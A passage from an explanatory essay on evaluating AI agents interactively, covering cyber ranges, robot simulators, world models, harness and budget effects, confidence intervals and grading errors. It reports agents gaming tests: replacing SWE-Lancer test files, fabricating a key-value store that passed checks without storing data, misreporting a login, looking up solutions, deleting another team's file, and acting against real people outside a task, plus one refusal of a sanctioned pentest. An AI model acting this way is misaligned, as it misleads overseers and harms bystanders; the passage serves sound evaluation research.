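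Human security teams vary just as much. In 2026 the US cybersecurity agency, CISA, carried out authorised attacks on two organisations at the same time, using the same methods. IntelFusions' *One SOC caught CISA's red team in 2 minutes. One never did* (2026) reports that staff at one organisation took affected machines off the network within 2 to 20 minutes, while nobody at the other responded. CISA's team still gained control of the central Windows system at both. An attack lasting 15 hours might have gone unnoticed at the second organisation, so an undefended range may be a fair test for some targets.

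### Authorised tests on a real network

*Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (Lin, Jones and colleagues, 2025) compared how well ten professionals and several AI agents found vulnerabilities in a university network of about 8,000 machines. Each valid finding earned points for its technical difficulty and severity. The researchers counted up to ten hours of work.

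The researchers' own harness, ARTEMIS, came second overall with 95.2 points when it used a mixture of models. The best professional scored 111.4 and the weakest 25.4. Three other combinations of harness and model also have scores on Cybench.

| Harness and model | Cybench (%) | University network (points) |
|---|---|---|
| ARTEMIS, GPT-5 | 48.6 | 53.2 |
| CyAgent, GPT-5 | 45.9 | 19.4 |
| CyAgent, Claude Sonnet 4 | 35 | 23.6 |

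With GPT-5, changing the harness made almost no difference on Cybench, but ARTEMIS scored nearly three times as many points as CyAgent on the real network. This makes sense because ARTEMIS can keep notes, run several agents at once and work for many hours, none of which helps much with a short challenge on one machine. CyAgent stopped on its own in under two hours. Within CyAgent, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 also swapped ranks between the two tests, but each had only one run on the real network, so the 4-point gap there could easily be chance.

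The real network also required the agents to notice flaws without being told they existed. Lin and colleagues had ARTEMIS look again for four vulnerabilities that it had missed and people had found, giving it different amounts of help. With the strongest hints, it found three. When it knew only which machine to examine, it found one, and it often reported something less important and moved on. These numbers are rough because the agent had only one attempt per hint level, but they suggest that it found recognising a flaw harder than exploiting it. A capture-the-flag challenge makes recognising flaws easier because the agent knows there is something to find, much as being asked whether to interrupt the baker helped in InteractiveBench.

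A real network also has no flag to confirm success. Only 82% of the findings from the best ARTEMIS configuration were valid, compared with 55% for the GPT-5 version. Eight of the ten professionals submitted only valid findings. In one case, the agent reported that it had logged in when the site had only sent it back to the login page.

Even this test lacked a normal defense, because the university's IT staff knew about it and approved suspicious actions that they would otherwise have blocked. In this respect, it was less realistic than a simulated network with an active defender.

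AISI has also used models to look for configuration errors in a test version of its own research platform. Over two weeks, its staff and the models found several real problems, which AISI then fixed. This is good evidence that the models are useful on real systems, but people directed the search, so it doesn't show how often an agent would succeed alone.

### When tests understate an agent

A small token budget can make an agent look weaker than it is. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) let models use up to 50 million tokens on each of 71 capture-the-flag tasks and up to 100 million on The Last Ones. They conclude from these and five other benchmarks that fixed budgets increasingly understate what newer models can do, as newer models make better use of extra tokens.

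AISI normally limits its isolated tasks to 2.5 million tokens, which keeps the results comparable over time. GPT-5.5 reliably solved all but one of the long tasks under this limit, and it solved the remaining one on every attempt when the limit was removed. AISI also says that GPT-5.6 Sol might have solved Zero Energy with more time, more tokens or different instructions. The contrast between no successes and a perfect record may therefore exaggerate the difference between Sol and the Astra models, although Irregular's results suggest that a large difference would remain.

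Refusals can also distort a score. In the university study, Claude Code refused the task and found nothing, while ARTEMIS completed it using some of the same models. AISI turned off the models' cyber safeguards for Zero Energy, which makes the result a better measure of the models' capability but a poor guide to what a member of the public could get them to do.

The agents in Zero Energy had no internet access, which a real attacker would have. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes how AISI tightened its controls on such access after agents in an earlier test acted against real people outside their task. But internet access can inflate scores. In one of Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues' runs, the agent collected 19 flags, but the researchers accepted only 14 because it had looked up published solutions.

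AISI describes the Zero Energy result as "a floor, not a ceiling". That is reasonable for similar undefended networks, where more time and better tools would probably help. For a company with an alert security team, the result could be too high or too low, because the lack of defenders made the range easier and the restrictions on the agent made it harder. AISI plans to run the next version both from outside the network and from inside it, which should at least separate the ability to break in from the ability to move around afterwards.

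## Robots in simulation and in the physical world

A tester can restore a simulated computer network after every attack, but a robot can do permanent damage during a physical test, such as dropping and breaking a plate. Robots also have to cope with noisy sensors, motors that never move exactly as commanded, and objects that keep moving while the robot's computer plans its next action. The smart-glasses assistant in InteractiveBench avoids most of these difficulties because it only gives advice, which someone else carries out.

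Tests on real robots are slow and expensive, so researchers often use simulators. A simulator is interactive, but its results can still be misleading if the simulated world responds differently from the real one. The program being tested is usually a policy, which is a learned model that takes in camera images and often a written instruction, and returns the robot's next movements.

### From jumps between photographs to continuous movement

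Some navigation tests give an agent written directions through a building, such as "go down the hall and turn left at the desk." Researchers built the standard version from panoramic photographs, about 117 per building. The agent moved by jumping from one photograph to a neighbouring one, 2.25 metres away on average. It couldn't bump into anything, and it always had its exact location.

*Beyond the Nav-Graph* (Krantz, Wijmans and colleagues, 2020) put the same routes and directions into 3D models of the buildings, where the agent moves 25 centimetres or turns 15 degrees at a time. Routes that had taken four to six jumps now took about 56 actions. The best agent reached its goal in 32% of attempts in buildings it had not seen in training.

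To compare the two versions, Krantz and colleagues converted this agent's routes back into jumps and submitted them to the older test's leaderboard. The agent scored 0.21 on success weighted by path length (SPL), and the best existing entry scored 0.47. Under SPL, a failed attempt scores zero and a successful one scores the shortest possible distance divided by the distance travelled. The comparison is rough because about a fifth of the leaderboard's routes were impossible in the 3D models, for example where the scans had holes, and the conversion distorted others. They estimate that these problems lowered their agent's score by about 0.10, which still leaves a large gap.

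The agents also differed in design and training, so two crude programs that picked a random direction and kept walking offer a better clue. One succeeded 16% of the time by jumping between photographs, and the other succeeded about 3% of the time in continuous space. Krantz and colleagues caution that these figures aren't directly comparable either, but neither program has any skill, so the network of photographs must have accounted for much of the first one's success. The scores are now only of historical interest, but both versions of the test were interactive, and the older one still left out most of the difficulty of moving through a building.

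### Sliding along walls

Kadian, Truong and colleagues (2019), in *Sim2Real Predictivity*, compared a navigation simulator with a real robot. They scanned a laboratory room containing cardboard obstacles and built a virtual copy. Nine models made the same trips in both rooms, for 810 runs in all. A run succeeded if the model stopped within 20 centimetres of the goal. The robot's wheel and motion sensors misjudged its position by about 40 centimetres on average, so the researchers added a laser scanner, which reduced the error to 7 centimetres.

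Their measure, the Sim-vs-Real Correlation Coefficient, is the Pearson correlation between the models' simulated and real scores. If model *i* scores *s*ᵢ in simulation and *r*ᵢ on the robot, and *s̄* and *r̄* are the averages, it is

Σ(*s*ᵢ − *s̄*)(*r*ᵢ − *r̄*) / √[Σ(*s*ᵢ − *s̄*)² × Σ(*r*ᵢ − *r̄*)²]

They first used the simulator much as a 2019 competition had, then changed its settings to maximize the correlation.

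| Measure | Original settings | Retuned settings |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation for success rate | 0.18 | 0.844 |
| Correlation for SPL | 0.603 | 0.875 |
| Pairs of models in the wrong order by SPL, out of 36 | 9 | 5 |

With the original settings, eight of the nine models succeeded on nearly every simulated trip, although their success on the robot varied widely. Three models had SPL scores of 0.80 or 0.81 in simulation but 0.74, 0.61 and 0.58 in the real room.

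Much of the problem came from collisions. A real robot stops when its bumper touches something, but when a virtual robot hit a wall at an angle, the simulator let it slide along the wall, as many video games do to make control smoother. The simulator also measured each step as a straight line from start to finish, even if that line passed through the wall. Models had learned to cut through corners this way, and some of their paths were measured as shorter than the shortest possible route.

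Kadian and colleagues tried eleven levels of random error in the robot's movements, each with sliding on and off. The best combination was no sliding and no random error. It is surprising that no random error worked best, because real motors do make errors. The researchers suggest that their model of the errors did not match the room's conditions.

The retuned correlations are probably a little too high, because the researchers chose the settings using the same nine models and the same room. They are also imprecise, since with nine models a correlation of 0.844 has a 95% confidence interval from roughly 0.4 to 0.97. But there is a good physical reason to turn off sliding, so at least part of the improvement should carry over to other robots. Testing in simulation would also save a lot of time, since the real trips took 40.5 hours and the simulated ones less than a minute.

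### Matching a simulator to a robot arm

Handling objects is harder to simulate than driving around a room, because the outcome can depend on friction, weight and exactly where the gripper closes. *Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation* (Li, Hsu and colleagues, 2024) introduced SIMPLER, a set of simulated scenes for testing policies trained on real robots. The researchers concentrated on reproducing how the arm moved and how the scene looked, rather than every physical detail.

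To match the real robot's movement, the researchers replayed recorded commands in the simulator and adjusted the stiffness and damping of the virtual joints until the arm followed the recorded path. Before this adjustment, the virtual gripper missed a Coke can that the real one had picked up. To match its appearance, they put a photograph of the real background behind the simulated objects and copied real colours and textures onto the objects and the arm. In a test with three policies, matching the background and a drawer but not the arm made the simulator's ranking of the policies less accurate than no matching.

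*A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) points out that correlations can be misleading when policies perform similarly. Small random differences can then change them a lot. Rank correlations also ignore how much the misordered policies differ in performance. Suppose three policies succeed 80%, 75% and 30% of the time on a real robot. A simulator that swaps the first two makes a much less serious mistake than one that swaps the last two, but Spearman's correlation is 0.5 in both cases.

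The SIMPLER team therefore proposed the mean maximum rank violation (MMRV), for which lower values are better. For each policy, it takes the largest difference in real performance between that policy and any other that the simulator ranks in the wrong order relative to it. It then averages these differences over all policies. The minor mistake above gives (0.05 + 0.05 + 0)/3 = 0.03, and the serious one gives (0 + 0.45 + 0.45)/3 = 0.30.

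The table shows how well three kinds of test predicted the real performance of six checkpoints (saved versions of policies), averaged over three groups of tasks.

| Test | Pearson correlation | MMRV |
|---|---|---|
| Error in predicting recorded movements | 0.308 | 0.375 |
| SIMPLER with randomly varied appearance | 0.778 | 0.143 |
| SIMPLER with matched appearance | 0.924 | 0.056 |

The static test in the top row did badly, even though its recordings came from real robots. An imperfect simulator that let the policies act was a much better guide, as in the driving tests.

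SIMPLER also revealed that a policy called Octo-Base was sensitive to the robot arm's appearance. Octo-Base never succeeded with the simulator's default arm colours, but succeeded 29% of the time with one set of corrected colours. When the researchers covered a real arm in gift wrap, Octo-Base's performance fell more than that of another policy, RT-1-X. SIMPLER's main limits are that it mostly covers rigid objects, needs fixed cameras and doesn't reproduce shadows accurately. Its results are therefore weak evidence about tasks such as folding laundry.

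### Comparing policies on real robots

Testing on a real robot avoids the simulator's errors, but a laboratory usually has time for only a few tasks. *RoboArena* (Atreya, Pertsch et al., 2025) spreads the testing over seven universities that have the same model of robot arm. An evaluator sets up any scene and task and runs two policies from nearly the same starting position, without knowing which policies they are. The evaluator scores each policy's progress from 0 to 100 and says which one was better.

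The project combined 612 such comparisons of seven policies into a ranking. The Bradley–Terry model, a standard way to do this, gives each policy a strength θ and sets the probability that A beats B at 1/(1 + e^−(θ_A − θ_B)). Atreya and colleagues extended it to account for differences in task difficulty and for policies that are better at some tasks than others.

To check the ranking, evaluators also ran the other five policies on every task, which brought the total to 4,284 runs. The order based on all these runs agreed better with RoboArena's ranking than with a conventional test of 17 fixed tasks. This comparison favours RoboArena somewhat, because its ranking and the reference order came from the same tasks. Still, about 100 comparisons were enough for a good ranking, so the method doesn't require an unreasonable amount of testing. However, because evaluators choose their own scenes,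 it is hard to isolate the effect of a single change, such as different lighting or a new camera angle.

Simulator developers now use RoboArena's ratings to check their own results. *MolmoSpaces* (2026) reports a Pearson correlation of 0.96 with RoboArena's results on picking up objects, and positive but less certain correlations for opening and closing things. *RoboLab* (2026) ranked four policies in the same order as RoboArena, although a random order would match one time in 24. *MESA* (2026) mostly agreed with RoboArena but reversed one pair in the middle of the ranking. MESA retrained the policies on simulated data because those trained on real data succeeded too rarely in the simulator to rank. Its comparison therefore suggests that the simulator can compare training methods, but not that it can test a finished policy before it is used on a robot.

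### Testing inside generated video

A learned world model is a video generator that replaces the physics simulator. It takes the latest camera images and the policy's chosen movement, and generates the images that should follow. The policy responds to those images, and the cycle repeats. Nobody has to build virtual objects by hand, and the test can start from a photograph. Quevedo, Liang and Yang (2025), in *Evaluating Robot Policies in a World Model*, found that an early version preserved the relative ranking of policies, even though it had trouble generating realistic contact with objects.

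In *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025), Google DeepMind's robotics team compared predictions from a version of its video model Veo with the results of more than 1,600 real trials. The system ranked eight checkpoints accurately on five tasks but predicted lower success rates than the real robots achieved. The team also tested the best policy after changing the background, adding toys to the scene or asking for an unfamiliar object. Predicted and real success rates across these changes had a correlation of 0.86, but this was based on only a handful of conditions. The episodes lasted only eight seconds, people had to judge the videos, and objects sometimes appeared in them from nowhere.

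Generated video is especially useful for testing actions that would be dangerous or expensive on a real robot. When the team told the simulated robot to grab a red block quickly, it touched a person's hand. When they told it to close a laptop, it did so without first removing a pair of scissors. The team saw the same unsafe behaviour when they recreated the scenes with real props.

World models also tend to turn failures into successes, which is a more serious problem for measuring success. In one example from *MiraBench* (2026), a robot fails to lift a milk carton, but the generated video shows it lifting the carton cleanly. This is probably because the models learn mostly from successful demonstrations. The AI systems that grade the videos can make the same kind of mistake. In *RoboWorld* (2026), GPT-4o sometimes gave top or nearly top marks to videos in which the scene had hardly changed.

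In *ProWorld*, Wang, Yan and colleagues (2026) added simulated missed grasps to a world model's training data. They then compared three policies' success rates in the world model with their real success rates on four tasks. The correlation was 0.95, compared with 0.33 and 0.67 for two other world models. It was already 0.93 without the missed grasps, so most of the advantage came from other parts of the design. The extra data mainly improved the estimates for weak policies. For a policy that never succeeds in reality, the fitted line predicts 18% success in the world model without the missed grasps and 11% with them.

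The correlation of 0.95 covers twelve combinations of policy and task, so a world model can score well partly by predicting which tasks are harder. The correlation is weaker evidence that the model could identify the best policy for a particular task.

World models can also make policies look more alike than they are. Two of the world models tested in *GroundedDream* (2026) overestimated success, especially for weaker checkpoints. In *PrimeSim* (2026), another model underestimated the three strongest of eight policies by 12 to 18 points. PrimeSim's own model ranked all eight correctly, with an average error of 2.8 points.

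Both papers used a conventional simulator as the reference, so these figures don't show how well the models would predict results on a real robot. PrimeSim's reference was LIBERO, a popular set of simulated tasks. Jiang, Tan and colleagues found in *What Are We Actually Benchmarking in Robot Manipulation?* (2026) that LIBERO failed several of their checks on whether a benchmark measures general skill. A world model that reproduced LIBERO's scores perfectly could still have the same faults.

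Even an accurate success rate may be little help in fixing a policy. *WorldFailBench* (2026), which tested seven world models, gives the example of a robot that fails while putting an object down in the reference environment but fails while carrying it in the generated video. A developer who relied on the video would look for the fault in the wrong place. A policy trained inside a world model may also learn to exploit the model's mistakes. *World Models for Robotic Manipulation* (2026) describes this risk, and the wall-sliding robots are an example of it.

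### When objects don't wait

The time pressure on a robot policy depends on its environment. A cup on a table stays where it is whether the policy takes a tenth of a second or a minute to choose its next movement, so RoboArena could run its policies on distant computers without the delay making much difference. But a ball rolling at half a metre per second moves 12 centimetres in 0.24 seconds, which may be enough to make a good grasp miss. Many simulators remove this time pressure by stopping the clock while the policy computes.

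*RoboDyna* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of pausing the simulation clock while a policy computes, using 30 simulated tasks for a two-armed robot. In most tasks, something moves or changes by itself. In one, the robot has to drop a ball into a passing toy train, and in another it has to turn off the heat before milk boils over. The researchers trained three policies on 3,500 demonstrations, then ran each from the same starting states with the clock paused during computation and with it running.

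| Policy | Average computing time (seconds) | Success, clock paused (%) | Success, clock running (%) | Outcomes that changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 0.11 | 19 | 16 | 85 of 700 |
| X-VLA | 0.16 | 11 | 12 | 63 of 700 |
| FastWAM | 0.24 | 6 | 5 | 34 of 700 |

The averages barely changed, but between 5% and 12% of individual outcomes did. The researchers attribute this to the delay, which makes the robot miss some opportunities and happen to catch others. Some of the changes may be ordinary variation between runs, which they could have measured by running the paused version twice. The effect was larger where timing matters most. On tasks with a repeating pattern of motion, π0.5 lost 15 points when the clock ran.

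These small average effects may understate the harm of time pressure, because the policies succeeded so rarely with the clock paused that their success rates had little room to fall. The policies also used new images infrequently. π0.5 carried out 50 movements over three seconds before using a new image, so an extra tenth of a second may have made little difference. A policy that tracked the ball continuously could be much more sensitive to delay.

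Twelve people with a background in robotics tried the same tasks, using the hardest version where a task had several. They controlled the simulated arms with a keyboard and succeeded in 50.2% of attempts, while the best policy succeeded in 14% under the same conditions. The true gap may be larger, because a keyboard is a clumsy way to control an arm and the participants had little time to practise.

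In a second condition, the researchers removed the arms and let people move the objects directly with a mouse and arrow keys. Success rose to 77.1%, so having to control the arms seems to have lowered people's success rate by about 27 points. The difference was largest when they had to act quickly. On tasks that required predicting an object's path, success was 67% with direct control but only 27% with the arms. On tasks where nothing moved until the robot acted, it was 62% with direct control and 53% with the arms. People evidently often knew what to do but couldn't move the arm into place in time.

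The policies had to use the arms, so their low scores could likewise come from poor control as well as misjudged motion. There is some evidence that FastWAM, which generates a video predicting what will happen, misjudged the motion. It never succeeded on a task where the motion in its predicted video was wrong. For the other two policies, Li and colleagues had only the robot's behaviour as evidence, which suggested that the policies mostly followed moving objects or waited for them, and rarely anticipated where they would go.

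## Errors that interactive tests introduce: harness, budget and grading

People did worse on RoboDyna's tasks when they had to control the simulated arms than when they could move the objects directly. A language model's score can likewise depend on how the test requires the model to act. It also depends on how long the model may work, whether the environment works properly and what the grader counts as success.

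An interactive score depends on the harness, budget, environment and grader as well as the model. A static test also has a prompt and a grader, but it has no tools that can break and no step limit. When the two formats disagree, part of the difference may come from these other components, so the interactive score is not necessarily more accurate, even though the test looks more like real work.

### The same actions through two interfaces

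Agents commonly act through one of two interfaces. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) presents each action as a named tool with labelled fields, while a command line takes typed commands. To take an apple from a fridge in a simulated home, an agent might fill in the "object" and "source" fields of a tool called "take", or type "take apple --from fridge".

In *Matched Capabilities, Different Behaviors*, Shi, Pang and Li (2026) gave six models the same actions through both interfaces. Their software translated every reply into a common internal form before carrying it out, so an action had the same effect however the model expressed it. The interfaces differed only in how they described the actions, what form of reply they required and how they presented feedback. The table shows scores (%) on household tasks (ALFWorld) and online shopping (WebShop).

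| Model | ALFWorld, command line | ALFWorld, MCP | WebShop, command line | WebShop, MCP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 44.8 | 41.8 | 58.3 | 64.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 44.8 | 35.1 | 59.5 | 56.8 |
| Qwen3-14B | 56.7 | 20.1 | 59.5 | 64.4 |
| Qwen3-32B | 73.9 | 78.4 | 61.6 | 65.7 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 99.3 | 95.5 | 83.0 | 83.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 56.7 | 67.2 | 84.5 | 83.3 |

Qwen3-14B and Gemini tied on ALFWorld when they used the command line, but Gemini led by 47 points when they used MCP. With the same switch, Qwen3-14B went from 12 points ahead of the much smaller Qwen3-4B to 22 points behind it. Neither interface was better in general, since Qwen3-14B did better with MCP on WebShop.

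Most of the differences were much smaller, with 15 of the 18 under 7 points when a third environment, ScienceWorld, is included. The scores of DeepSeek, the strongest model overall, always differed by less than 4 points, so the choice of interface may matter less for the best current models.

The interface affected both which actions the models chose and how often they made formatting mistakes. On WebShop, for example, Qwen3-14B clicked more and searched less with MCP. Shi and colleagues then changed the harness so that a model that chose a valid action but expressed it badly had to correct only the wording. This raised Gemini's score in all six combinations of environment and interface, by 0.8 to 9.0 points. Trouble with the interface therefore probably caused some of Gemini's original failures, although the smallest gains could be due to chance.

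### Changing the whole harness

The interface is only one part of a harness. *WildClawBench* (Ding, Dai and colleagues, 2026) tested four models in four harnesses on 60 tasks, such as arranging meetings by email, debugging code and making a report from a football match. The scores below are percentages and include partial credit.

| Model | OpenClaw | Claude Code | Codex | Hermes Agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
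| GPT-5.4 | 50.3 | 48.4 | 56.8 | 50.7 |
| GLM-5 | 42.6 | 31.0 | 38.9 | 46.4 |
| MiMo V2 Pro | 40.2 | 29.9 | 35.3 | 48.1 |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 33.8 | 32.0 | 35.8 | 37.1 |

MiMo scored 18 points higher in Hermes Agent than in Claude Code, which moved it from last place to second. GPT-5.4 came first in every harness, but its lead over MiMo ranged from less than 3 points to more than 21.

Runs in Claude Code took longer and more often reached the time limit before the agent had produced anything the grader could score. The 18-point gap between the two harnesses therefore reflects the time limit as well as their quality, and a longer limit might have reduced it.

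Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) made a broader comparison in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, with 21,730 runs across nine models and nine benchmarks. On Online-Mind2Web, GPT-5 in the SeeAct harness cost $171 to run and Claude Sonnet 4 in Browser Use cost $1,577, yet their accuracy differed by only two percentage points. Because both the model and the harness differed, the cost gap can't be attributed entirely to either. But Claude models generally did better in Browser Use and OpenAI's models did better in SeeAct, so a comparison in only one of the harnesses would have favoured one company. Using the same harness for every model therefore removes one variable but doesn't necessarily make the comparison fair.

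Faults in the environment can also lower scores. Kapoor and colleagues used a language model to examine logs from three benchmarks. They found obstacles such as a crashing browser or an unavailable file in roughly 40% of failed tasks, although the obstacle did not necessarily cause the failure.

### Limits on steps, tokens, time and money

An agent could keep working almost indefinitely, so testers have to set a limit. The kind of limit affects which agents do well.

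| Limit | Agents most affected | What could change the score without changing the model |
|---|---|---|
| Steps | Those that make many small moves | A harness that combines several actions in one step |
| Tokens | Those that reason at length or read long pages | A harness that shortens the history |
| Time | Slow models and harnesses | A busy server |
| Money | Expensive models | A price cut |

In WildClawBench, GPT-5.4 scored 50.4% with low reasoning effort, 52.6% with medium and 45.0% with high. The number of tasks on which it ran out of time rose from 4 to 7 to 15, so the time limit probably caused much of the drop at the high setting. In a separate test at the standard setting, doubling the time limit raised GPT-5.4's score from 50.3% to 56.5%. Time limits may not explain the whole drop, however, because Kapoor and colleagues found that more reasoning did not improve accuracy in 21 of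 36 comparisons across their benchmarks.

WildClawBench's tasks originally had time limits of 300 to 1,200 seconds. *Scaling Verifiable Environments for Long-horizon Work Agents* (2026) used the same benchmark with a limit of 24,000 seconds, at least 20 times as long, so its scores shouldn't be compared with those in the original paper.

A larger budget can also make interaction look more useful than it is. *AI Agents That Matter* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2024) found that calling a model several times could outperform complex agent designs on HumanEval at a much lower cost. If a static test allows one attempt and the interactive version allows dozens of calls, the difference in scores can't be credited to feedback until the static model gets a comparable number of attempts. The same paper recommends that buyers compare agents by dollar cost, since that is what they will pay. For researchers,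 prices are a poor measure of computation because they change quickly. The price of OpenAI's o3, for example, fell by 80% after its release.

### How little 100 tasks can show

Suppose agent A completes 60 of 100 tasks and agent B completes 50, with one run per task. If the tasks are a random sample of the work that matters, the standard error of a success rate *p* over *n* tasks is √[*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*]. This is 4.9 percentage points for A and 5.0 for B. Treating the two results as independent, the standard error of their difference is √(4.9² + 5.0²) = 7.0 points, and the 95% confidence interval is

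10 ± 1.96 × 7.0, or −3.7 to 23.7 points.

The data are therefore compatible with B being slightly better than A. The test would need more than 750 tasks for the confidence interval around an observed 5-point lead to exclude zero.

Because both agents attempted the same tasks, the tester can often get a narrower interval by looking at where they disagreed. If only A succeeded on *b* tasks and only B succeeded on *c*, the standard error of the difference is

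√[*b* + *c* − (*b* − *c*)²/*n*] / *n*

With *b* = 25 and *c* = 15, the interval is still −2.2 to 22.2 points. With *b* = 14 and *c* = 4, it is 1.9 to 18.1, so A is probably better. Readers can't calculate this interval from a leaderboard that publishes only the two totals.

Repeated runs also help, but only up to a point. Suppose A succeeds 90% of the time on half the tasks and 30% of the time on the rest. With *k* runs per task, the standard error of its average is

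√[(*V*_task + *V*_run/*k*) / *n*]

where *V*_task is the variation in difficulty between tasks, here 0.09, and *V*_run is the average variation between runs of the same task, here 0.15. Five runs per task reduce the standard error from 4.9 points to 3.5. Even unlimited runs could not reduce it below 3.0, because another 100 tasks might be easier or harder. To do better than that, the tester needs more tasks.

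Ding and colleagues ran four models three times each on WildClawBench and found standard deviations of only 0.7 to 1.9 points in the overall scores. Chance variation between runs is therefore unlikely to explain MiMo's 18-point change. These figures don't show how the scores would change with a different set of 60 tasks, though.

Scores on parts of the benchmark also seem less stable than the repeated runs suggest. GPT-5.4 averaged 69.0% on the six social tasks over the three runs, with a standard deviation of 2.1 points, but Ding and colleagues elsewhere report 87.6% for the same model, category and harness. Neither number is strong evidence for a buyer who wants an agent to arrange meetings.

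### Three ways to grade an agent

A grader can check the final state of the environment, check the trajectory or ask a language model to judge the result. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, found errors in all three while developing their Agentic Benchmark Checklist. They examined ten popular benchmarks and found flawed grading in seven. Seven also had tasks that an agent could complete without the intended skill or fail despite having it.

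Final-state checks allow any route to the goal, but they can pass an agent that did nothing. In 38% of τ-bench's original airline tasks, the customer asks for something impossible, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket, so the database should end unchanged. An agent that returns empty replies therefore scores 38% without looking up the ticket or explaining the rule to the customer, while an agent using GPT-4o scores only 35%.

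Final-state checks can also reject correct work. OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop computer tasks, includes 46 tasks in the Chrome browser. Changes to websites had broken 13 of these, often because the grader relied on page elements that no longer existed. The checklist's developers estimate that this lowered the UI-TARS agent's score on the Chrome tasks by 28 points.

Trajectory checks grade the steps an agent took, which can reveal a skipped identity check or a dangerous command. But an agent may be able to produce the evidence they look for without succeeding at the task. CVE-Bench tests attacks on web applications, including one in which the attacker tells a database to pause if a guess about its contents is correct, then measures the delay. The grader searched the database's log for the pause command but didn't check that the database had executed it. Agents could pass by putting the command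 anywhere in a query, which inflated the measured success rate by 32.5 percentage points. A trajectory check that accepts only one route can also fail agents that complete the task another way, as open-loop scoring does.

Model judges can grade work that has no single correct form, such as a poster or a written report. However, WebArena's judge accepted an empty reply when the right answer was that the request couldn't be fulfilled. Together with faults in its text matching, this raised scores by 1.4% to 5.2%.

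Model judges can grade well when they have a detailed marking scheme. On 20 outputs from WildClawBench, the judge's scores were all within 3 points of the average score from two people. The judge, GPT-5.4, was also one of the models tested. It scored its own five outputs an average of only 0.4 points higher than the people did, which suggests little favouritism, although five outputs are too few to rule it out.

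The effect of grading errors on a comparison depends on whether they affect the agents equally. If an agent truly succeeds on a share *s* of tasks, and the grader wrongly accepts a share α of failures and wrongly rejects a share β of successes, the measured score is

*s*(1 − β) + (1 − *s*)α

Suppose agent A actually succeeds on 60% of tasks and agent B on 50%. If the grader wrongly rejects 10% of each agent's successes and wrongly accepts 10% of its failures, A scores 58% and B scores 50%, so the gap shrinks but the order is still right. If the grader instead rejects no successes but accepts 5% of A's failures and 30% of B's, A scores 62% and B scores 65%, which reverses the order. The grader could accept more of B's failures because B exploits the test more often.

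### Agents that exploit the test

An agent with access to files and the internet can sometimes search for the answers or alter the grader while it works. A model in a static test can't do either, though it may have seen the answers during training. According to Zhu and colleagues' checklist study, an agent could score 100% on SWE-Lancer, a test of freelance programming tasks, without completing any of them. SWE-Lancer kept its test files in a password-protected archive, but the agent could replace them without knowing the password.

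An agent can also pass an untampered test without doing the work. *Reality Is the Final Verifier* (Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that had to speed up a key-value store, a simple database that saves each value under a name and returns it on request. The agent reported a sixfold increase in speed and passed every correctness test, but its program didn't store the values and would have lost customers' data in real use. The benchmark generated its values in a predictable way from a starting number, so the program kept only that number and recalculated each value when the test read it.

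Krentsel and colleagues attribute this to requirements that did not say the program had to preserve whatever values a customer supplied, and to test data that were unlike real data. They recommend fixing both. Unpredictable test values alone would probably have caught this trick, but an explicit requirement would help people spot others.

Some agents look up the answers. NIST calls this solution contamination, meaning that the agent uses information it would not have in the situation the test is meant to imitate. Kapoor and colleagues found eight cases in one web benchmark where an agent had located the official answer, for example in an online copy of the dataset. The harness can also cause contamination, as when one supplied with τ-bench included real test items among its worked examples. Kapoor and colleagues discovered this only after paying for the runs.

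Cheating can account for a large part of a score. In *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026), 22 models each attempted 23 cybersecurity tasks under three sets of instructions. With the ordinary instructions, 37.1% of successful runs involved cheating, such as finding a published solution or reading the flag from the test's own files. Without the cheated passes, the average pass rate fell from 41.5% to 26.1%, and some models' scores had been up to five times too high. Explicit prohibitions and warnings reduced the rate of cheating from 33.0% to 8.5%, although the rate rose for four models.

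NIST had earlier found cheating in only 0.3% of logs from Cybench. That figure covers all runs, including failures, and NIST acknowledges that its tool may have missed some cases. But the newer result is not isolated. Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, reports that all five models AISI tested on cyber tasks cheated.

Cheating may change the order of models' scores if some models cheat more often than others. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company launched in December 2026, tests how often agents cheat in 25 scenarios, and the rates differ enormously between models.

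| Model | Runs with cheating (%) |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0 |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6 |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8 |

The figures for Claude, Grok and Gemini 3.8 Flash come from InternetUA's news report *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

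Testers can't use these rates to correct scores on other benchmarks, because different tests offer different opportunities to cheat and Gray Swan's definition includes behaviour that might not raise a score elsewhere. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives the example of an agent that freed up disk space by deleting a large file that another team was using. Still, a tester comparing Grok with GPT-6.2 Astra on a test that allows shortcuts should expect α to be higher for Grok.

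Removing the cheated passes doesn't fully correct the score either, because a model that looked up an answer might have solved the task honestly if it had been unable to cheat. In Kouremetis's tests, the models' average honest success rate could therefore be anywhere from 26.1% to 41.5%.

Cheating also complicates comparisons between formats. A model that finds answers online may score higher on an interactive test than on a static one, and a tester could mistake the difference for skill at using feedback. The same cheating could hide another model's real loss of performance in the interactive format.

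### How to isolate the format effect

To measure the format effect, a tester has to keep everything else as similar as possible.

| Source of error | Control |
|---|---|
| Information | Give both versions the same advice and make the same facts available |
| Harness | Keep the model's settings and reply format the same, and repeat the comparison in a second harness |
| Budget | Allow similar computation, including several attempts in the static version, and check whether a higher limit changes the result |
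| Chance | Run each task several times in each format and compare results task by task |
| Environment | Restore the same starting state, and decide in advance which technical faults justify a new run |
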